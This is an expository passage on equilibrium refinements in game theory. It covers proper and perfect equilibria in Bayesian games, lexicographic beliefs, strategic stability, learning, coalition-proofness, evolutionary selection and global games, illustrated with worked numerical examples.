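When players have private information, we can apply Myerson's definition in two ways. We can rank mistakes separately within each type, as if every type were a different player. Or we can rank a player's whole plans, each of which gives an action for every type, by their average payoff before the player learns their type. The two methods can select different equilibria, as an invented example shows.

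Player 2 has two types, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Both types do best with action 2 whatever player 1 does, but other actions cost them different amounts:

| | Cost of slipping to 1 | Cost of slipping to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A (probability 0.9) | 1 | 5 |
| Type B (probability 0.1) | 5 | 1 |

Player 1 has only one type and chooses Low or High. Player 1's gain from choosing High instead of Low is −1 if player 2 plays 1, 0 if player 2 plays 2, and 2 if player 2 plays 3. The game has strategic complements because this gain rises with player 2's action and player 2's gains don't depend on player 1's action. In every equilibrium, both types of player 2 play 2 and player 1 is indifferent. Player 1 plays Low in the least equilibrium and High in the greatest.

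Let a be the probability that type A slips to 1, and b the probability that type B slips to 3. Each type's other slip is costlier and so much rarer, which means that we can ignore it if ε is small. Player 1's gain from High is then approximately

0.1 × 2b − 0.9a = 0.2b − 0.9a,

which is positive if b is more than 4.5 times a.

The definition ranks mistakes only within each type, so it does not relate a to b. Type A must slip to 3 much less often than to 1, and type B must slip to 1 much less often than to 3. If a and b are both 0.01, player 1's gain from High is about −0.007, so player 1 plays Low. If b is 0.01 but a is only 0.001, the gain is about 0.001, so player 1 plays High. Both equilibria are therefore proper.

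Suppose we apply properness to whole plans, of which player 2 has nine. The best plan is for both types to play 2. The next best is for type A to play 2 and type B to play 3, which lowers player 2's expected payoff by only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Every plan in which type A plays 1 lowers it by at least 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so each of these plans must be at most ε times as likely as the next-best plan. As ε shrinks, a becomes negligible compared with b, so player 1 strictly prefers High and only the greatest equilibrium is proper.

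Listing all the plans soon becomes impractical, since a player with 20 types and two actions has more than a million. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* that we can instead rank single slips by their average cost, assuming that the player otherwise does as well as possible. The player with 20 types then has at most 20 slips to rank. In the example, we only need to compare the average costs of type B's slip to 3 (0.1) and type A's slip to 1 (0.9).

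In a Bayesian game where every type has positive probability, ranking whole plans is a stricter requirement than ranking mistakes within each type. Multiplying the payoff losses from one type's mistakes by that type's probability does not change their order, so every ranking within types still holds. Ranking whole plans also adds comparisons between types.

These extra comparisons are hard to justify. If we swap the probabilities, so that type B has probability 0.9, type A's slip to 1 becomes the mistake with the smallest expected loss, and only the least equilibrium is proper. In each case, player 1 prepares for a mistake by the rare type and ignores mistakes by the common type, because a rare type's mistakes reduce its payoff only slightly on average.

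The comparisons also depend on the units in which each type's payoffs are measured. If we keep the original probabilities but multiply all of type B's payoffs by 10, each type's choices, the Bayes–Nash equilibria and the perfect equilibria stay the same. But type B's slip to 3 now loses 1 on average, which is more than 0.9, so the proper equilibrium switches from the greatest to the least. Ranking whole plans makes most sense for a person who chooses a plan before learning their type and takes care over the plan as a whole. Ranking within types fits better if types stand for different people, or if payoffs matter only once a type is known.

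When a player moves more than once, ranking mistakes separately at each decision can be a stricter test than ranking whole plans. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, gives an example in which a player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. If we rank mistakes at each decision, the player should stop immediately, because a later mistake might leave them with 0. If we rank whole plans, continuing and then choosing 1 is also proper, because it gives the same payoff as stopping. In a Bayesian game where each type acts once, a player cannot make such a later mistake.

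Zhang and colleagues show that finding a proper equilibrium under the whole-plan definition is exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. This surprised them, because the standard construction, which sorts all the plans by payoff, is intractable even in Bayesian games. With two players, we can test whether an equilibrium is perfect by looking for weak dominance, but testing whether one is proper is NP-hard.

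### Beliefs instead of mistakes

One can also read trembles as slight uncertainty about what others will do, as Hillas notes, so proper equilibrium does not require anybody to make mistakes. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) makes this precise by giving each player an ordered list of probability distributions over the others' actions. The first is the player's main theory of how the others will play, and the rest are backups. The player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under the main theory and uses the backup theories, in order, only to break ties. Such beliefs are called *lexicographic* because the comparison works like alphabetical order.

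One action of an opponent is *infinitely more likely* than another if it first receives positive probability at an earlier place on the list. With two players, Blume and colleagues show that an equilibrium is

- perfect exactly when some lists of this kind support it and give every action positive probability somewhere, and
- proper exactly when the lists can also *respect preferences*, meaning that if an opponent strictly prefers one action to another, the player considers the preferred action infinitely more likely.

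They illustrate the difference with a symmetric game that also has strategic complements:

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Both players choosing the same action is again an equilibrium for each of the three actions. Action 2 weakly dominates action 1, so "both play 1" is not perfect. In "both play 2", a player whose main theory is that the other plays 2 is indifferent between 2 and 3. If the backup theory is that the other plays 1, the player prefers 2, so the equilibrium is perfect. But an opponent with the same main theory expects a payoff of 2 from playing action 3 and only 1 from playing action 1. Proper equilibrium therefore requires the player to consider the opponent infinitely more likely to play 3 than 1, which makes 3 the better choice. Only "both play 3", the greatest equilibrium,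 is proper.

In Myerson's game, the same reasoning leads to lower actions. A player who expects the other to play 2 must consider 1 infinitely more likely than 3, and so prefers 1 to 2.

In the two-type example, player 1's main theory is that both types play 2. If we rank whole plans, the first backup theory that matters must have type B playing 3 while type A still plays 2. If we rank within types, that backup theory may instead have type A playing 1, or give both possibilities some weight.

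Lexicographic beliefs also show which actions we can safely delete. Blume and colleagues prove that a proper equilibrium remains proper if we delete the actions that a player likes least in it. In the modified version of Wolitzky's game, M is player 1's worst action, and (U, R) is still proper without it. If we instead delete D, which is less bad for player 1, (U, R) is no longer proper because the backup theory relies on D.

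Games with three or more players require two further assumptions. Any two players must hold the same beliefs about a third, and each player must treat the others' actions as independent, even in the backup theories. Without these assumptions, lists that give every action positive probability somewhere support all admissible equilibria, not just the perfect ones. Blume and colleagues call this form of independence stringent and "perhaps not totally compelling".

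### Comparing mistakes by different players

Myerson's definition compares mistakes only when the same player makes them. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* (Milgrom and Mollner, 2021) adds comparisons between players. One consequence is that everyone considers any deviation that leaves the deviator's payoff unchanged in equilibrium more likely than any deviation that lowers the deviator's payoff, even if different players make them.

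Suppose Ann and Bob each choose between staying and moving. Moving doesn't change Ann's payoff but lowers Bob's by 1. A third player, Carl, chooses Low or High. His gain from High is 0 if both stay or both move, −1 if only Ann moves, and 1 if only Bob moves. The game has strategic complements if moving is the low action for Ann and the high action for Bob. Consider the equilibria in which Ann and Bob both stay. If Ann moves with probability x and Bob with probability y, Carl's expected gain from High is y − x.

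Properness requires only that Bob rarely moves. It does not compare x with y, so Carl may choose either action. In an extended proper equilibrium, Ann's costless deviation is more likely than Bob's costly one, so x exceeds y and Carl chooses Low. If moving instead costs Ann 1 and Bob nothing, Carl chooses High. This comparison does not depend on payoff units, since a cost of zero is zero on any scale. However, extended properness does not settle the two-type example if we treat the types as separate players, because both relevant deviations are costly.

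Milgrom and Mollner describe their concept using a larger symmetric game in which players come from a common pool, may end up in any role, and tremble as in a proper equilibrium. In two-player games such as Myerson's, the extended concept coincides with ordinary proper equilibrium.

Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, instead interpret trembles as deliberate experiments by people who do not yet know how others behave. How often one player trembles relative to another then depends on their incentives to experiment. In several of their examples, this selects an intuitive equilibrium, while perfection and properness rule out no equilibria.

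### Existence

Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and Milgrom and Mollner proved the same for extended proper equilibrium. According to *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021), Myerson used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that ε-proper profiles exist. His result covers Bayesian games with finitely many types and actions under both rankings, because we can treat either the original players or their types as the players of a finite game.

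The equilibrium may involve randomisation, as in the game of Koriyama and Núñez. But if a finite game has strategic complements and its actions lie on a single scale, we can use a variant of iterated best responses to find a pure proper equilibrium:

1. Each player ranks their actions from best to worst against the others' current strategies, with the lower action first if there is a tie. The player then uses the actions with probabilities proportional to 1, ε, ε² and so on.
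2. When the others' probabilities shift towards higher actions, increasing differences ensure that any higher action ranked ahead of a lower one stays ahead. The player's own probabilities therefore shift upwards too, or stay the same.
3. If all players start with their lowest action ranked first and their highest ranked last, higher actions can only move forward in the rankings. There are finitely many rankings, so the process stops, and the profile at which it stops is ε-proper.
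4. Some combination of rankings must recur for arbitrarily small ε. As ε vanishes along these cases, each player's top-ranked action takes all the probability, so the limit is a pure proper equilibrium.

We can also start with the highest action first. In Myerson's game, both players' rankings then change as follows if ε is small:

| Round | Ranking, best action first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
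| 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

After that, nothing changes. Without trembles, best responses starting from the top would stay at "both play 3". With trembles, players first leave action 3 because it is weakly dominated. Action 3 then falls to last place because it is the mistake that lowers payoffs most, and this makes 1 better than 2. The iteration from the bottom starts with the ranking 1, 2, 3 and stays there.

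With finitely many types, the same procedure gives a pure equilibrium that is proper within types. Under Van Zandt and Vives's conditions, this equilibrium is also monotone, because higher types gain more from higher actions and so rank them higher.

With a continuum of types and finitely many actions, the theorem of He and colleagues does not establish properness, because its trembles are the same for every type and properness requires them to depend on each type's ranking of actions. The iteration still works under Van Zandt and Vives's conditions if types are single numbers, but it needs two limits. For a given ε, each type's ranking can change only finitely many times, so it eventually settles. Rankings also rise with type, so by Helly's theorem they converge at almost every type along some sequence of ε shrinking to zero. The limit is monotone and proper within types. Ranking whole plans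 makes little sense here, because a mistake by a single type of probability zero does not change a plan's expected payoff.

The definition does not work with infinitely many actions. Suppose a single person can choose 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or 1, and receives the number chosen. An ε-proper strategy would have to give 1/2 at least 1/ε times the probability of 0, give 2/3 at least 1/ε times the probability of 1/2, and so on. If 0 has any positive probability, these probabilities eventually exceed 1, so no ε-proper strategy exists, even though the best choice is 1. With a continuum of actions, a player must give most individual actions probability zero, so comparing their probabilities restricts nothing.

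One could instead define proper equilibria as limits of proper equilibria in games with finer and finer grids of actions, but such limits can still be weakly dominated. In the pricing game with whole cents, the equilibrium in which both firms charge one cent is proper as well as strict, but its limit as the grid gets finer is the zero-price equilibrium, which is weakly dominated. Finite approximations can also miss some equilibria. Flesch and colleagues cite a game with a completely mixed equilibrium that is not the limit of solutions to any finite approximation. There are several competing definitions of perfection for games with infinitely many actions, and there appears to be neither an agreed definition of properness nor a general existence theorem for it.

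## Strict equilibria: when trembles leave both extremes standing

In Myerson's game, properness could rule out "both play 2" only because each player was indifferent between 1 and 2. When every type strictly prefers its equilibrium action, neither perfection nor properness rules out the equilibrium. The least and greatest equilibria of the five-type investment game are both strict in this sense.

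### Why a strict preference survives

Take a strict equilibrium of a finite game. Let d be the smallest amount that any type loses by switching to another action, and let R be the most by which the others' actions can change the gain from switching. If the others depart from their plans with probability ε, a type still loses at least d − εR by switching. This is positive whenever

ε < d/R.

So the intended actions remain the only best responses under all sufficiently small trembles, and the equilibrium is perfect.

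A strict equilibrium is also proper. As long as every type is very likely to play its equilibrium action, that action remains its best reply. Every other action is then at most ε times as likely, so play stays close to the equilibrium. Myerson's fixed-point argument therefore still works when restricted to profiles near the equilibrium, and it gives an ε-proper profile among them for every small ε.

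In the five-type game, the smallest loss from switching is 0.15 in both equilibria. Type 0.85 faces this loss in the low equilibrium, and type 0.15 faces it in the high one. So d is 0.15 and R is 1, and both equilibria survive any trembles with a probability below 0.15. The true margin is wider. The low plan remains optimal as long as p stays between 0.15 and 0.5. If each type errs with probability at most ε, p can fall to 0.3(1 − ε) or rise to 0.3 + 0.7ε, so the low plan remains optimal if ε is below 2/7, or about 0.29. By symmetry, the same bound holds for the high plan.

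### The mixed equilibrium survives too

In the middle equilibrium, p is 0.5 and type 0.5 invests half the time. Most trembles would move p away from 0.5 and end this type's indifference, but a change in how often it intends to invest can return p to 0.5.

Suppose every type trembles with probability δ, and a trembling player invests with probability m. If type 0.5 intends to invest with probability x, then

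p = δm + (1 − δ)(0.3 + 0.4x).

For δ = 0.1 and m = 0.9, p equals 0.5 when x is about 0.39. For the same δ and m = 0.1, x must be about 0.61. A suitable x exists for every m if δ is below 2/7, and this x approaches 0.5 as δ shrinks. So every pattern of small trembles leaves an equilibrium close to the original one. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean call an equilibrium with this property *strictly perfect*. Strict perfection is weaker than Wolitzky's true perfection, which requires the original plan itself to stay optimal.

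When more players invest by mistake, type 0.5 has to invest less often on purpose, even though mistaken investment makes investing more attractive. Type 0.5 is indifferent, so it has no reason of its own to make this adjustment.

### Cutoffs with a continuum of types

With a continuum of types, the cutoff type is indifferent, so a cutoff equilibrium is not strict. But the cutoff type has probability zero, so every cutoff equilibrium of the investment game is still perfect under the type-by-type definition. This includes the unstable equilibrium at 0.5 in the uniform game with b = 2.

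Trembles move the stable and unstable cutoffs in opposite directions. If 5% of choices are trembles and 90% of those are towards investing, the equilibrium cutoff in the stable uniform game with b = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to about 0.481, so more types invest on purpose. In the game with b = 2, the unstable middle cutoff rises to about 0.544. Again, the unstable equilibrium persists only because players respond to extra investment by investing less.

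The type-by-type definition is lenient in another way. When b = c = 1 and types are uniform on [0, 1], every cutoff between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and every one of them is perfect. But if both players tremble with probability δ and invest in a fraction m of their trembles, the cutoff x must satisfy

x = δ(1 − m) + (1 − δ)x,

and the only solution is x = 1 − m. If trembling players invest 70% of the time, the cutoff is 0.3, however rare the trembles are. No single cutoff has an equilibrium near it for every pattern of trembles, though the set of all cutoffs does.

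### Strategic stability

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed testing sets of equilibria instead of single ones. In the version van Damme presents, a closed set of equilibria is *stable* if every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property.

Wolitzky's game shows why one might want a set of equilibria rather than a single one. Player 2's best action depends on whether player 1 trembles more often to M or to D. The stable set consists of (U, L) and (U, R), the least and greatest equilibria. At least one of the two remains an equilibrium under any given trembles, but neither does under all of them.

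Using sets of equilibria as solutions also helps when the order of deleting dominated strategies matters. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution to survive such deletion. In this game, the order determines which of the two equilibria remains, so no single equilibrium can meet the requirement. The set of both equilibria can, if we require only that it contain a solution of each reduced game.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean note that a strictly perfect equilibrium is a stable set by itself. So the low, middle and high equilibria of the five-type game are three separate stable sets. Battle of the sexes is a game in which two people want to go out together but disagree about where. Van Damme points out that its mixed equilibrium is also stable under all the definitions he reviews, even though the slightest error in beliefs would make players abandon it.

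Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean show in Theorem 2 that a supermodular game with sequential better-reply security has a stable set consisting only of pure, perfect equilibria. Finite games always meet the security condition. When trembles are added to a finite supermodular game, it remains supermodular and so has a pure equilibrium. If the trembles are small enough, this is also an equilibrium of the original game, because they cannot eliminate a strict gain from deviating. The set of all pure equilibria therefore meets every requirement for stability except perhaps minimality, and we can obtain a minimal set by removing members one at a time until no more can be removed. For infinite games, Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean use Zorn's lemma to find a minimal set.

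The theorem does not determine whether the set contains low or high equilibria. But a variant of an example by van Damme shows that stability can be more selective than properness. Suppose both players of the investment game know that t = 0.5, and player 1 can take a sure payoff of 0.2 instead of playing, in which case player 2 gets 0. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 stays out | Player 2 invests |
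|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | 0, 0 | 0, −0.5 |
| Player 1 takes 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 0 |
| Player 1 invests | −0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The game has strategic complements if the rows and columns are ordered from low to high. In the least equilibrium, player 1 takes the 0.2 and player 2 plans to stay out. This equilibrium is proper because player 1 loses less by staying out than by investing alone, so staying out is the more likely mistake. But if player 1 invests by mistake more often than he stays out by mistake, player 2 prefers to invest, and player 1 then gives up the 0.2. No equilibrium remains near the original one, so no stable set contains it. The greatest equilibrium, in which both invest, is strict and therefore stable.

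The reasoning behind this result is called *forward induction*. If player 1 turns down 0.2, it would be foolish to then stay out and get 0, so player 2 should conclude that player 1 means to invest.

Kohlberg and Mertens were dissatisfied with their definition. A stable set can consist of disconnected pieces, as in Wolitzky's game, where it omits the mixtures of L and R. In a three-player example by Faruk Gul, a stable set does not contain the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mertens later proposed a stronger definition that avoids both problems, and every strict equilibrium still satisfies it.

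### Learning removes the mixed equilibrium

We can rule out the middle equilibrium of the five-type game by considering what happens when players' beliefs are slightly wrong. In *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, Echenique and Edlin (2004) prove that an equilibrium in which at least two players randomise is unstable if complementarity is strict, meaning that the gain from a higher action always rises when others choose higher actions. Arbitrarily small errors in beliefs can start a learning process that never returns to the equilibrium.

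Their result rests on two assumptions about learning. First, players choose a best response to their current beliefs, without trying to influence future play. Second, a player's beliefs do not shift downwards when all the play they observe is at least as high as anything they had thought possible. Players who estimate probabilities from past frequencies meet the second assumption. So do Bayesian learners, if the strategies they consider possible can be ranked from low to high.

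Suppose the players of the five-type game see each other's whole plan after every round, and each starts out believing that the other uses the high plan with probability 0.51 and the low plan otherwise. Both then strictly prefer the high plan. Seeing each other use it makes them consider it even more likely, so they keep using it. If they saw only actions, an unlucky run of low types could push their beliefs back down, even though they would see investment 70% of the time.

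However, errors in opposite directions can correct each other. Suppose each player uses past frequencies to estimate how likely the other is to play the high plan. Player 1's estimate starts slightly above 50% and player 2's starts equally far below. Player 1 then plays the high plan and player 2 the low one, so player 1 lowers its estimate and player 2 raises its own. Their estimates keep crossing 50% in ever smaller steps and converge to the mixed equilibrium, though the players never coordinate. Echenique and Edlin's theorem allows for this because it requires only that some small errors lead permanently away from the equilibrium.

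In Harsanyi's model, small private differences in payoffs replace randomisation. Echenique and Edlin show that the resulting equilibria are unstable too, if these differences are small enough relative to the error in beliefs. In the investment game with b = c = 1 and types uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, even the smallest error grows. If players expect investment with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, successive best responses raise the probability to 0.55, then 0.75, then 1.

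Learning doesn't help us choose between the least and greatest equilibria. Echenique (2003), in *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*, shows that both are pure when actions lie on a single scale, so discarding mixed equilibria eliminates neither. *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* shows that when a game has several equilibria, none can attract play from every starting point.

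### Agreements between players

If players can talk before they act, those in a bad equilibrium may agree to leave it together. In *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts study equilibria that are immune to any such agreement the participants would have an incentive to keep. The greatest equilibrium is the only immune one if every player's payoff rises with the others' actions, and the least is the only immune one if payoffs fall with the others' actions.

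The argument builds on the ranking of equilibria by payoff. Both players of the five-type game would gain by moving from the low equilibrium to the high one, and neither would then want to break the agreement. If some players in a larger game agree to move away from the greatest equilibrium while the rest keep their actions fixed, the agreement holds only if the new actions form an equilibrium among the players who agreed. None of these actions can be higher than before, because best responses would then lead to an equilibrium above the greatest one. The participants would therefore all choose lower or unchanged actions, and none would be better off.

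Coalition-proofness can conflict with perfection. In the binary game where each player gets a bonus of 2 whenever the other chooses 1, "all play 1" is the coalition-proof equilibrium because it gives both players a higher payoff, but it is not a perfect equilibrium.

Coalition-proofness also assumes that players believe each other's promises. A promise to invest is credible in the five-type game, because a player who intends to stay out gets 0 whatever the other player does and so has no reason to lie. If each player received a bonus whenever the other invested, even a player who intended to stay out would promise to invest.

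When players have private information, the members of a coalition can also agree to misreport their types, and Moreno and Wooders (1996) allow for this. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, study coordination games in which players privately prefer different outcomes. They look for equilibria that survive further communication and renegotiation. In these equilibria, players reveal which outcome they prefer but not how strongly, never miscoordinate, and choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. The result can therefore depend on the players' types instead of always being the low or the high outcome.

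### Rare random choices in a large population

In evolutionary models, a population can settle on one of several strict equilibria without any agreement among the players. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob consider a population that tends towards more successful actions but occasionally chooses at random. As random choices become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the equilibrium that is hardest to leave by chance. In symmetric games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, this is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, whose action is the better response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action.

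Suppose 100 people each earn t − 1 from investing, plus the share of the others who invest, and everyone reconsiders each round. If t = 0.6, investing is worthwhile when more than 40% of the others do it. If nobody is investing, 40 people investing at random are enough to make everyone else invest. If everybody is investing, at least 61 people must drop out at random before the rest follow. If each random choice has probability ξ, the first event has a probability of order ξ⁴⁰ and the second of order ξ⁶¹. As ξ shrinks, the second becomes negligible relative to the first, so in the long run everyone almost always invests.

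If t = 0.4, the numbers are reversed and the population almost always stays out, although everyone would earn 0.4 if all invested. Coalition-proofness would select investment in both cases.

In the five-type game, the same count gives a tie. Moving up from p = 0.3 to the point where type 0.5 switches requires random choices by 20% of the population, and so does moving down from p = 0.7. A subsidy of 0.02 for investing would break the tie, since leaving the low equilibrium would then require random choices by 18% of the population, and leaving the high one would require 22%.

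The long-run outcome may take a very long time to arrive. With t = 0.6 and a 1% chance that each person invests at random, the probability that 40 of 100 people do so in the same round is less than 1 in 10⁵². In a group of 10, where four are enough, this happens about once in 500,000 rounds. The prediction is therefore more relevant to small groups than to large ones, unless random choices accumulate or spread locally.

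Kandori and Rob (1995), in *Evolution of Equilibria in the Long-Run*, extend the method to games with more actions and give a general algorithm for finding the selected equilibrium. With strict complementarity, selection depends on the depth of an equilibrium's basin of attraction, or roughly how strongly best responses pull the population back, rather than on the basin's size. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe (2004), in *Equilibrium selection in supermodular games with mean payoff technologies*, examine the modeller's assumption about rounding. When players respond to the population's average action, their ideal response may fall between two available actions and must be rounded to one of them. In earlier work on players who want to match the average, Kaarbøe and a co-author found that the rounding rule could decide which equilibrium was selected. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe show that in supermodular games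 with a unique, continuous best response, rounding makes no difference if the available actions are close enough together.

People who look ahead can also leave a strict equilibrium, even without random choices. In the model of Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2003), in *Monotone Methods for Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics*, people commit to an action for a random period that lasts one unit of time on average, and discount future payoffs at a rate θ. Suppose nobody invests at first, but everyone expects all those who get a chance to switch to start investing. Over the first person's commitment, the discounted average share of investors is 1/(2 + θ), so investing pays

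t − 1 + 1/(2 + θ).

With t = 0.6, this is positive if θ is below 0.5, and the expectation is self-fulfilling. An expectation that everyone will stop investing is not self-fulfilling, because the average share of investors would still be at least one half, and investing is worthwhile if that share is above 0.4. So when people are patient, foresight selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games, as do noisy signals about t.

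In games with three players, foresight may not select a single equilibrium. Oyama and colleagues give an example in which a project succeeds only if all three choose the same action. The game has two strict equilibria, and patient players can move from either one to the other if they expect everyone else to do so.

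## Small doubts about payoffs and beliefs

A strict equilibrium survives small trembles because the small chance of another player's mistake cannot outweigh the definite loss from deviating. Small doubts about payoffs, however, can eliminate a strict equilibrium. If one player may have unusual payoffs, the other has a reason to act differently, which gives the first player a reason to act differently even when their own payoffs are the usual ones.

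In Yildiz's version of the investment game, both players have the same type θ, and both know it. If θ lies between 0 and 1, "both invest" and "both stay out" are strict equilibria. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied what they called *global games*, in which each player instead sees a slightly noisy signal of the payoffs. For games with two players and two actions, they proved that as the noise vanishes, repeated elimination of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the investment game, players then invest if θ is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below.

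### How elimination from both ends meets at one half

Morris and Shin (2001), in *Global Games: Theory and Applications*, work through this game. Each player's signal equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before seeing their signals, players consider every value of θ equally likely. (No true probability distribution does this over the whole number line, but players' beliefs after seeing a signal are well defined.)

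A player with signal x expects θ to be x on average. The player also expects the other's signal to be x on average, with a standard deviation of √2·σ. If the other player invests at signals above a cutoff k, the gain from investing is

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2·σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The gain rises with x, so the best response to a cutoff is another cutoff.

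At signals above 1, investing is worthwhile even if the other player never invests. At signals below 0, it loses money even if the other player always does. These two facts start the elimination. With σ = 0.1, it proceeds as follows:

| Round | Players must invest above | Players must stay out below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.637 | 0.363 |
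| 6 | 0.601 | 0.399 |

In round 2, for example, a player with a signal of 0.1 stays out because the other player's signal may well be below 0. Both columns converge to 0.5. A player whose signal is exactly at the other's cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, so the expected gain from investing is x − 1/2. Therefore, 0.5 is the only cutoff that is a best response to itself.

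The two cutoffs converge more slowly when there is less noise, but they converge to the same point. For σ = 0.01, the second-round cutoffs are 0.973 and 0.027. With no noise, elimination stops after the first round, because every cutoff between 0 and 1 is a best response to itself.

Players can be almost certain that investing together is profitable and still stay out. Let σ = 0.006, and suppose both players see a signal of 0.4. Each is at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of this, and so on for ten levels. Both investing would be an equilibrium if they had common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, but in the global game both must stay out.

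### Why the source of the uncertainty matters

A game with independent private types can have several equilibria, as in the earlier example with types between 0.4 and 0.6. There, a player of type 0.6 knows that the other's type is almost certainly lower, and no type has a dominant action. In the global game, a player considers the other's signal equally likely to be higher or lower, whatever their own signal is. Signals at which one action is dominant always exist, even if they are far from those the players actually see.

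Public information can restore multiple equilibria. Suppose both players know that θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. By Morris and Shin's method, the equilibrium is unique if σ is below about 0.034. If σ is 0.1, there are three equilibria, with cutoffs at signals of about −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Players almost always invest in the first equilibrium and almost never in the last. A player with a very low signal expects the other player's signal to be higher, because both know that θ is probably near 0.5. A global game therefore has a single equilibrium only when private signals are precise enough compared with what everyone knows.

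### More players and more actions

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the result to any number of players and actions. They assume that actions are strategic complements at every θ, that higher values of θ make higher actions more attractive, and that the lowest actions are dominant when θ is very low and the highest when it is very high. As the noise vanishes, only one strategy profile survives elimination, but which one survives may depend on the distribution of the noise.

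The distribution doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected in the two-player investment game, even if the players value investing differently. Let the parameter be θ₁ for player 1 and θ₂ for player 2, both moving with the same underlying state. Whatever cutoffs the players use, the probabilities that each assigns, at their own cutoff, to the other investing add up to 1. A different distribution only changes how far apart the cutoffs must be to produce given probabilities. To invest, player 1 must assign a probability of at least 1 − θ₁ to player 2 investing, and player 2 must assign at least 1 − θ₂ to player 1 investing, so both players invest in the selected equilibrium if θ₁ + θ₂ > 1.

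In symmetric games with many players and two actions, everyone uses the same cutoff. A player at the cutoff is then equally likely to have the highest signal, the second highest and so on, so each possible number of other investors is equally likely. If the payoff from investing is θ − 1 plus the share of others who invest, the expected share is 1/2 and the cutoff is again 1/2. With asymmetric players or more actions, players may use several cutoffs, and the probabilities of others' actions can depend on the noise distribution.

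Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2009), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, list the cases in which counting players and actions settles the question:

| Players and actions | Symmetric games | Asymmetric games |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, two actions each | Never depends on noise | Never depends on noise |
| Two players, one with two actions and one with more | Not applicable | Never depends on noise |
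| Two players, three actions each | Never depends on noise | Can depend on noise |
| Two players, four actions each | Can depend on noise | Can depend on noise |
| Three or more players, two actions each | Never depends on noise | Can depend on noise |
| Three or more players, three actions each | Can depend on noise | Can depend on noise |

The selected equilibrium also does not depend on which payoff variable the players are uncertain about. A modeller of a currency crisis would select the same equilibrium whether they added noise to the profit from a successful attack or to the strength of the central bank, except in some borderline cases.

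A symmetric game from Morris and Shin shows how the selection works with three actions. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| Own action | Other plays 0 | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The game has strategic complements, and in each of its three strict equilibria both players choose the same action. A global game selects "both play 0". If action 1 were removed, it would select "both play 2", because against an opponent equally likely to play 0 or 2, action 2 has an expected payoff of −0.5 and action 0 has −1.

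To see why, we can use a method of Basteck and colleagues. Let action 0 be dominant at low signals and let the table apply at all higher ones, and ask whether play can climb to 2 as signals rise. Suppose both players move from 0 to 1 at one cutoff and from 1 to 2 at a higher one. Let q be the probability that a player at the lower cutoff assigns to the other being above the higher cutoff. By symmetry, a player at the higher cutoff assigns the same probability to the other being below the lower one. The gains from moving up are then

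- 5q − 1.5 at the lower cutoff, and
- 0.5 − 2q at the higher cutoff.

The first requires q to be at least 0.3 and the second requires it to be at most 0.25, so play cannot reach 2. It cannot stop at 1 either, because with only one cutoff, q is 0 and the gain from moving up is −1.5. This reasoning holds for any noise distribution that is the same for both players.

Adding a middle action can also move the selection up. In an example from Basteck and colleagues, three lenders decide whether to refinance a firm. Keeping the money pays 1. An unsecured loan pays 0, 2/3 or 2 if neither, one or both of the other lenders also lend. If these outcomes are equally likely, the loan pays 8/9 on average, so the global game selects no lending.

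Now suppose lenders can also make secured loans. A secured loan pays 2/3 if nobody else lends, 4/3 if only one other lender lends or if both others make secured loans, and 3/2 if both others lend and at least one of those loans is unsecured. The secured loan beats keeping the money, with an average payoff of 10/9. When the two kinds of loan are compared, the unsecured one averages 14/9 and the secured one 13/9. The global game now selects unsecured lending by everyone, although nobody uses the new option. By the same stepwise comparison, a middle equilibrium is selected if its action beats both neighbouring actions.

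### What people do in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels found only small differences between groups with public and private information in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). The details below come from their earlier version of the study, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001).

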